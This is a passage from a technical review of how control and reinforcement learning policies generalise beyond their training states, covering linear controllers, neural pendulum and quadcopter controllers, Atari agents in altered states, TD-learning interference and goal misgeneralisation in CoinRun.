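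Which coordinates the cost includes can matter as much as the horizon. In the two-dimensional swap with H = 2, suppose the cost includes only the first coordinate. After the start, the only cost arises at step 2, when the state returns to e₁. The actions at e₁ and e₂ affect that cost equally, so one gradient step with learning rate 1/2 corrects both completely. Razin and colleagues prove the same for any dimension D, provided H is a multiple of D.

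The systems in both propositions are special, so Theorem 1 considers a random one. Each entry of A comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D, and training uses one arbitrary nonzero start. With probability 1, the first D states of the uncontrolled trajectory, x₀, Ax₀, …, Aᴰ⁻¹x₀, span the whole space. A single gradient step with a small enough learning rate then gives some extrapolation on average:

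E_A[E_opt(K after one step)] < E_A[E_opt(K_no-ext)],

where E_A is the average over random systems. When D is large, this improvement also occurs with high probability in a single random system. But the theorem covers only the first step, and beating the baseline is a low bar. It does not imply that a fully trained controller acts correctly in new directions.

Experiments with fully trained linear controllers fit the same pattern. On random systems, the controllers extrapolated partially to starting states not seen in training, and lengthening the horizon from 5 to 8 improved extrapolation. Making B and Q random as well improved it significantly, which the theory does not yet explain.

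### Why the smallest controller is the wrong one

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) among those that fit the data perfectly. Applying that result to control would wrongly predict K_no-ext, which Razin and colleagues prove is always the perfect-scoring controller with the smallest norm. Any action in a direction outside the training starts adds to the norm without improving the best training score.

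In the swap example, controllers that extrapolate better have larger norms. The squared norm is 1 for the baseline, 1.25 for the trained controller at H = 2, 1.64 for the trained controller at H = 8, and 2 for the fully correct controller.

The regression result relies on fixed inputs, which make every update a combination of the training inputs. In control, every update is a combination of visited states, which can include states other than the starting ones. If these add no new directions, as in the identity example, a controller that reaches a perfect score is again the smallest one that does. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

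### Neural controllers for a pendulum and a quadcopter

Neural controllers complicate the theory even when the system is linear. In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) studied systems whose state is a single number, controlled by networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Without constant offsets, such a network multiplies positive states by one number and negative states by another, so it can represent the wrong rule u = −|x|. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe show that gradient steps on the network's weights change these two multipliers differently from gradient steps on the multipliers themselves, and give conditions under which training reaches the optimal multipliers with high probability.

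Razin and colleagues tested neural controllers on two nonlinear systems, using ReLU networks of depth 4 and width 50. The first was a simulated pendulum, which the controller had to swing upright and hold there. Training used two starting positions, about 29 degrees to either side of upright. The test positions were much lower, including one with the pendulum hanging straight down. After 100 time steps, the controller had brought the pendulum to within about 2.5 degrees of upright from all five starting positions.

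The tests used new starting states, but training had probably covered much of the same region. An untrained network produces almost no torque, so early in training the pendulum falls from near the top and swings through the lower angles. The test states were not exact repeats, because the pendulum passes through these angles at speed in training but started at rest in the tests.

For comparison, Razin and colleagues trained a second network to succeed from the training starts and fail from the test starts, where its training target was the pendulum hanging down, and it did both. This shows that success from the training starts did not guarantee that the first controller would succeed elsewhere. Using the second network as the baseline also makes their normalised cost score generous, because a controller can score well just by doing much better than one trained to fail.

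The second system was a simulated quadcopter with a 12-number state that had to hover at a height of 1 metre. Training used seven starting states at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, and testing used five at 0.5 metres. Razin and colleagues describe extrapolation as near-perfect in both systems, but the quadcopter's final states are more mixed. After 50 steps, or one second, three of the five flights were within 0.04 metres of the target height and a fourth was at 0.88 metres. The fifth was at 0.50 metres and falling at about 3 metres a second.

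Performance was worse on flights that began farther from the training starts. In a repeat that added starts at 0.25 metres, all five flights from that height were still descending at 1.4 to 3.1 metres a second when they ended. Their final heights ranged from 0.70 to 1.14 metres, so some were near the target height but not hovering.

In another test, four training starts were 0.5 metres to one side of the target and a fifth was at the target. The controller was also flown from starts up to 1.25 metres to one side. It ended within about 0.15 metres of the target position in each horizontal direction, although several flights were still tilted or moving fast. This result is harder to explain by the states visited in training, because an uncontrolled quadcopter falls without drifting as far sideways as those starts. Razin and colleagues conclude that nonlinear systems need a better measure of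 exploration than whether training visited a given state.

### Choosing where training starts

Razin and colleagues suggest that choosing starting states deliberately could greatly improve extrapolation. For example, suppose A keeps the first coordinate unchanged and doubles the second. An uncontrolled system that starts from e₁ stays on the first axis, but one that starts from (1, 1) moves to (1, 2), and those two states span the plane. Training from that single start therefore covers both directions, although this does not guarantee that the controller learns the right action. When A is the identity, an uncontrolled system stays where it starts, so no single start is enough to cover both directions.

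In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025), Mehra, Capone and Schneider trained a simulated agent to cross a narrow passage between lava pits. Training episodes began from states in a few expert demonstrations, more often from states where recent episodes had ended quickly, since a short episode suggests that many actions there lead into the lava. The agent learned faster than agents trained with competing methods, and it succeeded more often when tested from a separate set of starting states.

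Choosing uniformly among the demonstrated states or favouring states near the goal did much worse. Neither method produced good policies within the training budget, so their poor results from new starts partly reflect slow learning. A fixed estimate of which states were dangerous worked even better at first, but success from new starts later declined because the policy needs practice on different states as it improves.

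Experiments in robot manipulation suggest that training from a wide range of starting states helps. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) started simulated episodes with the gripper away from an object, close to it, holding it in the air, or with the object near its goal. The resulting policies succeeded in 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing on a table leg and 90% at inserting a drawer. Competing methods that learned from 100 successful demonstrations did substantially worse when starting positions varied widely. Narrowing the range of grasps in the training starts also reduced success on the table-leg task. However, the main success rates were measured on the same range of starts used in training, so they show the value of covering more states but don't test whether the policies work outside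 that range.

Some control methods use the system's trajectories to decide where to train next. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) mixes training states from inside and outside the region where the current controller works, then extends the training region to include states along successful trajectories. Uniform sampling would be wasteful because, for a pole balanced on a cart, the final working region filled less than 1% of the training region. *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference* (2025) uses each controller to gather data for the next, which in experiments took up to ten times fewer samples than unguided collection.

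## Simulated bodies and simple machines in new states

The range of starting states used in training also matters for simulated bodies that walk, hop and swim. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) found that policies trained from a narrow set of starting states worked only near the motion they were trained on, even when the policy was linear.

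### Simple policies for locomotion

At the time, most researchers used multi-layer neural networks for simulated running and walking. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained two simpler kinds of policy on six standard bodies. The linear policy computes joint torques as u = Wx + b, where x lists joint positions, velocities and sometimes contacts with the ground. The radial-basis policy first converts x into a fixed set of nonlinear features, and only the weights on those features are trained. The researchers compared the final scores with published scores for neural networks.

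| Task | Linear | Radial basis | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

With exploration noise switched off, the radial-basis policy beat the network on every task but Ant, and the linear policy was never more than 14% behind the network. With the noise on, the radial-basis policy beat the published network scores on only three tasks, but the benchmarks still did not require a deep network.

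They also did not need a policy that worked in many states. The walker began each episode upright and close to its walking cycle. After a small push, it fell and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after its heading was changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies trajectory-centric. The linear policy failed because it was fitted to a narrow band of states, and a policy does not learn the right action in directions of state space that training never visits.

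### How far a correction carries

The two simple policies differ in how widely they apply what they learn in one state. A textbook radial-basis policy has the form

u(x) = b + Σ wᵢ exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖²/2ν²),

where each cᵢ is a fixed point in the state space and ν sets the width of the bump around it. Far from all the points, every bump is close to zero and the action returns to b.

Rajeswaran and colleagues used an approximation built from sine waves with random directions and phases. A single sine wave extends across the whole space, but with many of them, the influence of one state on another falls off as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ν²). They set ν to roughly the average distance between two observations. An ordinary gradient step that corrects the action in one state then changes the action one average distance away by 61% as much, two distances away by 14% and three away by 1%. (Their training method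 rescales these steps, so the figures are a guide to the features, not a record of the training.)

In a linear policy, a correction made at x′ changes the action at x in proportion to x·x′ + 1, where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The change grows as x moves further out in the direction of x′, which helps if the correction is right across the whole state space but hurts if it is right only within the walking cycle.

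### Pushes, turns and wider starts

Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the tasks to train more global policies. Some walker episodes began with the body lying on the ground, and the swimmer and ant began at random headings. The reward included terms for standing at the right height or facing the right way, and episodes no longer ended when the body fell. Under these conditions, the hopper learned to get up and then hop forward. On the walker, a policy with 500 sine features scored best, followed by a neural network. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait.

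They then measured how far the swimmer, walker and hopper travelled after disturbances not included in training. They changed the swimmer's heading by up to 90 degrees either way, and pushed the walker and hopper for half a second. Policies trained from diverse starts did better than those trained from narrow starts, with or without early termination. The radial-basis policies were the more robust kind.

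The pushes were new, but training had partly covered the states they led to. A walker that has trained from starting positions on the ground has already practised what it must do after a fall. The test is therefore good evidence that varied starting positions widen the region where a policy works, but weaker evidence that the policy works beyond that region.

### Saturation in the double integrator

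A network's behaviour far outside its training region depends partly on its activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) studied this with the double integrator, an object on a frictionless track. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and the action is an acceleration between −5 and 5. The policy must bring the object to rest at p = 0.

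The fastest method is to accelerate fully towards the target, then brake fully. Braking from speed v covers a distance of v²/10, so the object should switch when that distance remains. On a graph of position against velocity, the boundary between accelerating and braking is therefore a curve. An object starting from rest should switch halfway to the target.

| Starting distance | Distance left at the switch | Speed at the switch | Speed divided by distance left |
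|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 20 | 14.1 | 0.71 |

The networks used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues analysed simplified networks without constant offsets, in which a first-layer unit with weights w computes tanh(w·x) for a state x. If w·x is 3, the output is 0.995, and doubling the state raises it to 0.99999. Far from the origin, almost every first-layer unit outputs either −1 or 1, depending only on which side of a line the state lies. The later layers then receive the same numbers along a ray from the origin, so the action stops depending on distance. The boundary between accelerating and braking becomes a straight line, with a strip around it where the action changes smoothly.

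A straight line through the origin has a single ratio of speed to distance, so it can match only one row of the table. Suppose a policy switches to braking at a ratio of 1.41, which is right for a start at 10. An object that starts at 40 then keeps accelerating until 11.9 remains, when its speed is 16.8. It needs a distance of 28.1 to stop from that speed, so it stops 16.3 beyond the target. With a ratio of 0.71, which is right for a start at 40, an object that starts at 10 begins braking with 7.3 remaining instead of 5, and then creeps towards the target.

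Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in trained networks. A network with a steep boundary was nearly optimal from the closest start but overshot from 20 and 40. One with a flatter boundary did well from 40 but approached slowly from 10 and 20. Four reinforcement learning algorithms all produced boundaries that curved near the origin and straightened further out, which suggests the architecture is the cause.

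One network failed outright because several of its boundaries fanned out from the origin, leaving a region between them where position, velocity and acceleration all had the same sign. Zhang and colleagues call this region a dead zone. An object that entered it accelerated away from the target and never returned, because the zone widens with distance. This is a wrong rule that holds over an unlimited region, like u = −|x| in system 1.

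Zhang and colleagues describe overshoot as unavoidable, but this is true only for large enough starts. Shrinking the first-layer weights tenfold moves saturation ten times further out, and a network with enough units can approximate the curve within any fixed range. Their result therefore predicts how a tanh policy will eventually fail, but the distance at which it fails depends on the trained weights.

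### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

ReLU units do not level off for positive inputs, so a ReLU network can keep increasing its output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks to reproduce known functions and examined their outputs outside the training range. Along any direction from the origin, a straight line fitted the outputs almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), starting close to the edge of the data. For two-layer networks under idealised training, they proved that

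f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥh as t grows,

where v is a direction and βᵥ is a slope that can differ between directions.

The networks extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered all directions, but their errors were much larger when some coordinates had only one sign in training. In system 2, a ReLU network trained on states between 0 and 3 could learn the slope −2. At x = 1,000 it would then give the correct action, −2,000, whereas the lookup gives −6. But the training data contain no negative states, so they do not determine the slope below zero.

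| Type of policy | Action far outside the training data | Can its push keep up with system 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | grows in proportion to distance | yes, if the slope is between −3 and −1 |
| Radial basis, textbook form | returns to a constant | no |
| Radial basis, sine features | varies within fixed limits | no |
| tanh network | settles to a constant in each direction | no |
| ReLU network, unlimited output | follows a straight line in each direction | yes, if the slopes on both sides are in that range |

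Continuing a policy in a straight line beyond its training range does not solve the double integrator, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The ReLU networks that Xu and colleagues tested did not extrapolate quadratic functions, and when Zhang and colleagues briefly tried ReLU policies with offsets, the boundaries were also straight. A tanh network can be the better choice, since those that Xu and colleagues tested extrapolated well when the target was itself a tanh function and the training range was wide enough.

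The behaviour of one unit is an unreliable guide to the behaviour of a whole network. A GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged on both sides.

### Bad episodes behind a good average

A short formula seems safer than a network, because an engineer can read it and see what it will do in any state. Cyranka, Church and Lessard tested this in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) on two standard problems, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared deep networks with small networks and algebraic formulas, most of which they had fitted to the deep networks' actions and then tuned for reward.

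One pendulum formula came from earlier work by Landajuela and colleagues:

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. In the simulator used for training, it scored as well as the deep network. Cyranka and colleagues then changed only the numerical method that turns the equations of motion into steps. The training simulator updates the velocity first and uses the new value to update the position, while the alternative uses the old velocity.

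| Pendulum controller | Average score, training simulator | Average score, alternative simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 |
| Formula fitted to the deep network | −165 | −659 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The formulas' scores fell because some trajectories never settled upright. Cyranka and colleagues call a trajectory persistent if it stays at least a set distance from the target for the whole episode. They searched for the worst ones with an evolutionary algorithm and proved by computer that many of them exist. The proofs use ranges of numbers instead of single values so that rounding errors cannot produce a false result. Some of these trajectories are periodic orbits, which repeat forever.

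In the training simulator, the Landajuela formula brought the pendulum upright from all 100 sampled starts. With time steps between a fifth and a fiftieth of the original length, it has periodic orbits under both numerical methods. Shorter steps follow a real pendulum more closely, so the formula's success depended partly on the simulator's coarse time steps. One of the fitted formulas has a periodic orbit even in the training simulator, so the problem can be found without changing the simulator.

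In the training simulator, the worst 1,000-step episode the search found for a fitted formula scored −9,869.6. A pendulum that hangs motionless throughout gets the same score, because the penalty at each step is π², or about 9.87. The fitted pendulum formulas give zero torque in that state because every term contains sin θ or ω, which are both zero there. The deep network's worst episode scored −426.

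Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more persistent bad solutions. The pendulum results support this, but the cart and pole results support it less clearly. When they kept the training step length but switched to the other numerical method, a small network's worst penalty in an episode was about 2.7 million, against 41,000 for the formula, while the deep network had no comparable failure. When they also halved the step, the deep network's worst penalty was about 396,000 and the formula's about 11,000. The comparison also covers only a few controllers, and fitting a formula to a network's actions can introduce errors that a formula designed from the physics would not have.

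A formula that applies everywhere can thus be wrong in places that an average over random starts misses. Short formulas are easier to check than deep networks, but they still need checking before they can be considered safe global rules. Cyranka and colleagues could prove bounds on the penalties for the formulas. For the deep cart-and-pole network, the ranges grew too wide over a long episode, and they could prove only that it had periodic orbits, which were small oscillations near the target.

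### Replaying actions without feedback

Some locomotion tasks need little information about the state. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, drove simulated joints with simple oscillators that used no sensor readings and got respectable results in five environments. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a policy responds usefully to its state. Deep reinforcement learning policies also lost more performance than the oscillators when sensors became noisy or failed.

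The open-loop replay test from the droplet experiment checks this for a particular policy. *Using reinforcement learning to probe the role of feedback in skill acquisition* (Terpin and D'Andrea, 2025) applied the test to a spinning cylinder in a small water channel. A reinforcement learning agent set the cylinder's rotation rate 30 times a second for a minute, to either raise or lower the drag. It observed the drag, the rotation and a camera-based estimate of the flow. Terpin and D'Andrea recorded the commands from all 60 episodes in each of three training runs per goal, then replayed each sequence five times after letting the water settle.

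Averaged over all stages of training, the replays raised drag by 19.3%, about 3 percentage points less than the agent achieved with feedback. When the aim was to lower drag, the replays reduced it by 30.8%, and their average difference from the agent was close to zero, though with three runs the true difference could be about 6 percentage points either way. The replays matched the agent only in average drag. The frequencies at which drag fluctuated differed three to four and a half times as much between the agent's episodes and the replays as among the replays.

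These results show that a fixed sequence is enough to get nearly the same average drag when the conditions match, but not that the agent had memorised a sequence. In system 2, the global rule u = −2x starts from 10 by pushing −20, which brings the state to 0, and then does nothing. Replaying those actions from 10 gives the same result, as it would for any policy in a system without randomness. From 10.1, the replay leaves an error of 0.2, which then doubles at every step, while the rule pushes −20.2 and brings the state to 0. The turbulence in the water channel never repeats exactly, so a successful replay there shows that average drag in this task is not very sensitive to differences in the flow.

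A failed replay, like the droplet's, shows that the policy needed feedback. If the replay succeeds, we still can't tell whether the policy ignores its observations or responds to them in ways that made little difference that time. Terpin and D'Andrea list several possibilities, including reduced sensitivity to some inputs and a rhythm generated by the agent's internal memory.

Feedback mattered much more during training. Without the flow estimate, none of ten runs learned to raise drag well. Their final increase averaged 1.8%, compared with 25.5% for agents that had the estimate. Yet simply rotating the cylinder back and forth 0.8 times a second raises drag by 26.6%. Learning this is hard partly because drag usually falls before it rises, so the early reward discourages the right actions. An agent can therefore need detailed observations to find a behaviour that a fixed sequence of actions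 can reproduce.

Terpin and D'Andrea did not test the agent or the replays under disturbances, but they propose doing so by changing the initial wake, the timing of the actions or the incoming flow. If the agent kept its performance under such changes and the replays did not, the agent would have to be using feedback, though a lookup could use feedback too.

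## Video games restarted from altered states

Researchers can change one detail of a video game's state and leave everything else alone, which is hard to do in a water channel. Witty, Lee and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using an agent that had learned to play the Atari game Amidar well. In one example, they filled in a single line on the board before play began, and the agent's score fell to about a tenth.

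### Reachable and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort the states of a game by whether the agent could get there from its usual start:

- On-policy states are those the agent visits when it follows its own policy.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy could visit but this one does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy can get to.

They call good performance in on-policy states repetition, in off-policy states interpolation and in unreachable states extrapolation. Good performance requires the agent both to predict its own results and to play well:

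|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β.

Here v̂(s) is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from state s, v_π(s) is the reward its policy actually collects from there, v*(s) is the most any policy could collect, and δ and β are small tolerances. For interpolation and extrapolation, both conditions must also hold whatever action the agent takes first.

Suppose an agent on a grid starts at a fixed square on the left. At every step it has to move one column to the right, and it may also move up or down a row. It can never get to the top left corner, but if an experimenter puts it there, it can still reach the goal, so the corner is a fair place to test it. A screen of random pixels would not be a fair test, because it corresponds to no state of the game.

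These definitions don't use ranges, hulls or distances, so an unreachable state can be almost identical to a familiar one. Their main advantage is that they can expose a lookup table. A table filled in during training with every reachable state could pass the tests of repetition and interpolation perfectly without containing any rule. Only an unreachable state is sure to be missing from the table. This also helps an outside evaluator who has no record of the training, because the agent may have visited any of the off-policy states while exploring.

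### Five changes to Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of tracks and scores the first time it covers each segment. Five enemies patrol the tracks, and touching one ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote a simulator that closely mimics the game and lets the experimenter set variables such as the enemies' positions and which of the 88 segments the player has already covered. The normal game always begins in the same state, has no randomness, and moves the enemies on a fixed schedule.

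The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It received the last four frames of the game as greyscale images. Witty and colleagues made five kinds of change before play began, each of which produced an unreachable state.

| Change | Size | Score of a benchmark agent trained with this change, as % of the ordinary agent's |
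|---|---|---|
| Remove enemies | one to four | 14 |
| Shift an enemy along its path | 1 to 20 steps | 74 |
| Add a line segment | one | 94 |
| Fill line segments | one to four | 77 |
| Move the player | a random free position with some space around it | 90 |

They recorded total reward and the value error, v̂(s) − v_π(s), which is positive when the agent expects more reward than it gets. The benchmark agents in the table control for difficulty. Four of them did fairly well, which shows that a network of this kind can learn to play under those changes. The 14% for removed enemies is odd, since fewer enemies should make the game easier. It probably reflects poor training, so it is not much use as a control.

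To create off-policy states, Witty and colleagues gave the agent control partway through games played by people or by other trained agents, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game.

### An agent that stands still

The agent's value errors were small and evenly spread around zero when it began from the normal start. It always overestimated value in off-policy and unreachable states, and its scores were lowest where the overestimates were largest. Episodes were shorter and errors larger from unreachable states than from off-policy ones.

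Filling segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and an enemy often caught it before it covered a single segment. Difficulty cannot explain this, because the benchmark agents for these two changes reached 77% and 90% of the ordinary score. Filling four segments also removes less than 5% of the board.

Witty and colleagues then compared the network's last-layer features in the altered states with its features in training states. The altered states where the agent did worst were the furthest from anything in training. This fits a local response, but the correlation doesn't show that distance caused the failure.

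However, the agent had not simply memorised a sequence of moves. Because the game has no randomness, replaying the normal moves on a board with one extra filled segment should earn nearly the normal score. Looking up moves using only the positions of the player and the enemies would also have worked well. The trained network did worse than either method would have, because its moves depended on whether that segment was filled, which should hardly have mattered.

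### Random openings, smaller layers and longer training

The most effective remedy was to begin each training episode with 50 random moves. This almost doubled the agent's reward from human starts and under all five changes. With a shifted enemy, the agent scored nearly as much as the benchmark agent trained on that change. Random moves lead only to reachable states, so practice in more of these states also improved play in unreachable states. A wider range of starting states similarly helped the simulated walker and hopper.

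Smaller networks also generalised somewhat better. Of the reductions in size, halving the fully connected layers helped most, but removing the last convolutional layer also helped, particularly when the enemies changed. Reward in the normal game kept rising until about 50 million actions, but agents saved earlier in training did slightly better in altered states.

Witty and colleagues also tested whether agents that generalised better had learned more reusable visual features. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of each network for 25 million steps against enemies that moved by a different rule. The agents trained with more exploration showed no consistent advantage, so better performance in altered states is not good evidence that a network has learned features that suit a new version of the game.

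### Measuring how far an update spreads

As with the linear and radial-basis policies, a correction to a deep network in one state can change its output in others. Researchers call this effect interference, even when it helps. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it with the inner product of two gradients:

ρ = ∇J(A) · ∇J(B),

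where J(A) and J(B) are the network's losses in states A and B. A small gradient step of size α that corrects B changes the loss at A by about −αρ. If ρ is positive, learning about B also improves A. If ρ is zero, as it is between two entries of a table, learning about B does nothing for A.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, look at many states at once. They update the network on one state, record how its output changes in all the others, restore the network and repeat this for the next state. Each update fills one row of a matrix. Suppose the states are x = 1, 2 and 3, and compare a table with an estimate θx that has a single parameter θ. With the same error in each state and a suitable learning rate, the changes are:

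| State corrected | Changes at 1, 2, 3 in the table | Changes at 1, 2, 3 in the estimate θx |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 6, 9 |

The table's matrix has rank 3, because no row can be built from the others. The matrix for θx has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the first. Lyle and colleagues use an approximate version of rank, called the update rank, to judge how closely a network resembles a table.

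A network with a low update rank can still learn an incorrect rule. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network needs interference to extrapolate at all, but may still extrapolate wrongly with a lot of it.

### Why value learning can produce local responses

A DQN learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each action, it moves its estimate towards the reward received plus γ times its own estimate for the next state, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Using its own estimate as part of the target is called bootstrapping. This lets the network learn before the game ends, but the target can be wrong.

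Errors that alternate from one state to the next have a much larger effect on TD learning than errors shared by every state. Let γ be 0.99. If every estimate is too high by 10, the target is too high by 9.9, and the network sees an error of only 0.1. If estimates are alternately 10 too high and 10 too low, a state that is 10 too high has a target that is 9.9 too low, and the network sees an error of 19.9. Lyle and colleagues prove that in a table, an error pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as

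e^(−t(1 − γλ)),

where λ is 1 for a constant pattern and −1 for one that reverses at every step. The alternating pattern therefore disappears 199 times as fast. If the table instead learned from the total reward actually collected, every pattern would shrink at the same rate.

A network trained this way first fits the jagged part of the value function, where neighbouring states need different corrections, and learns the smooth part late. Lyle and colleagues argue that this early phase leads the network to treat neighbouring states separately, and that this tendency persists.

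Bengio and colleagues give an example of why sharing updates between neighbouring states can hurt. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1, and a network's estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each estimate is 1 below the next, so they all need to rise, and an update that spreads to the neighbours helps them all. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are the same size but alternate in direction, so an update that spreads makes about half the estimates worse.

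Bengio and colleagues and Lyle and colleagues both found table-like learning in Atari agents. Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one moment of Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix or Seaquest and measured how its loss changed up to 30 steps before and after. When the targets came from a trained expert network, the update also improved estimates for about 10 steps in either direction. With ordinary TD learning, the benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with some optimisers it was slightly negative. Relying less on bootstrapping made the gradients of neighbouring states more similar. Lyle and colleagues found that DQNs trained on games with frequent rewards developed update matrices like those of a table, while networks trained without any reward kept a low update rank.

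Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so they at least partly avoid these targets. Many, including PPO, are actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates values to guide the actor's training. Lyle and colleagues measured the update rank of both on Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. When actor and critic shared no parameters, the critic had the highest update rank early in training and the actor had one of the lowest, but the actor's rank later overtook the critic's. Bengio and colleagues tested a pure policy-gradient method on a game in which the agent uncovers and classifies images, and found mostly weak and inconsistent links between interference and generalisation. There is much better evidence that TD learning makes value estimates local than that policy gradients prevent local policies.

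As a remedy, Lyle and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the final policies of PPO agents, so that the copies never trained on the early, jagged targets. The copies did as well as the originals or better on new Procgen levels, with clear gains in five games. This supports their explanation, but the copies also learned from fixed targets, which could help for other reasons.

Witty and colleagues' agent learned by temporal-difference methods, so a value function that acts like a lookup table could explain its collapse. They did not train a policy-gradient agent on Amidar for comparison.

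### CoinRun and the moved coin

CoinRun shows how an agent can fail even when the rule it has learned carries over to new states. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which a character starts at the far left of a generated level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

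In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. The agents had learned something like "move right", which worked as well as "get the coin" on every training level. Similarly, u = −|x| works as well as u = −x on the four training states of system 1.

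The number of levels probably explains why the agents learned a rule for running and jumping instead of a memorised route. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when training reuses a limited set of levels, the best policy for that set may depend on recognising each level and repeating what worked there before. A background image or a rare arrangement of enemies can identify a level. The advantage of recognising levels shrinks as their number grows. Amidar, with one board and one start, is the extreme case in which memorising has no disadvantage.

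Langosco and colleagues tested which unintended rule the agent had learned. The coin always lay next to a wall in training, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes where an agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. The critic, however, assigned its highest values to states just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible there made no detectable difference. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the goal, although they were trained together on the same reward.

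A success rate would have hidden much of this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5% because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may exist because the trained agent was better at staying alive, and when observed it ran straight past coins.

Langosco and colleagues separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill more formally by comparing how probable a path is under a policy that seeks some goal and under a fixed table that maps the square ahead to an action. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route got 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't yet replace tests like the permeable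 wall.

### Training with some coins moved

Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with the coin moved in a fraction of the levels. Moving it in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and larger fractions reduced it further. Running to the end no longer earned the reward on those levels, so even a small share of them distinguished that rule from going to the coin.

This result does not show that the agents extrapolated, because their training now included randomly placed coins like those in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is better evidence of extrapolation, because its agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level and could then collect coins placed anywhere.

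The amount of variation an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. As they spread the cheese over a larger region around the corner, the agent got better at finding it elsewhere, but it kept relying on position until the region was quite large. In a different maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was tested with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong, because the agent could not tell from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

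### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many Atari games, using agents trained for 200 million frames on only the original games. They built HackAtari, which alters a running game by changing values in its memory, and mostly used it to make games easier or to change only their appearance. If an agent fails at an easier game, added difficulty can't be the reason.

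| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player appears as a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong: opponent stays still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

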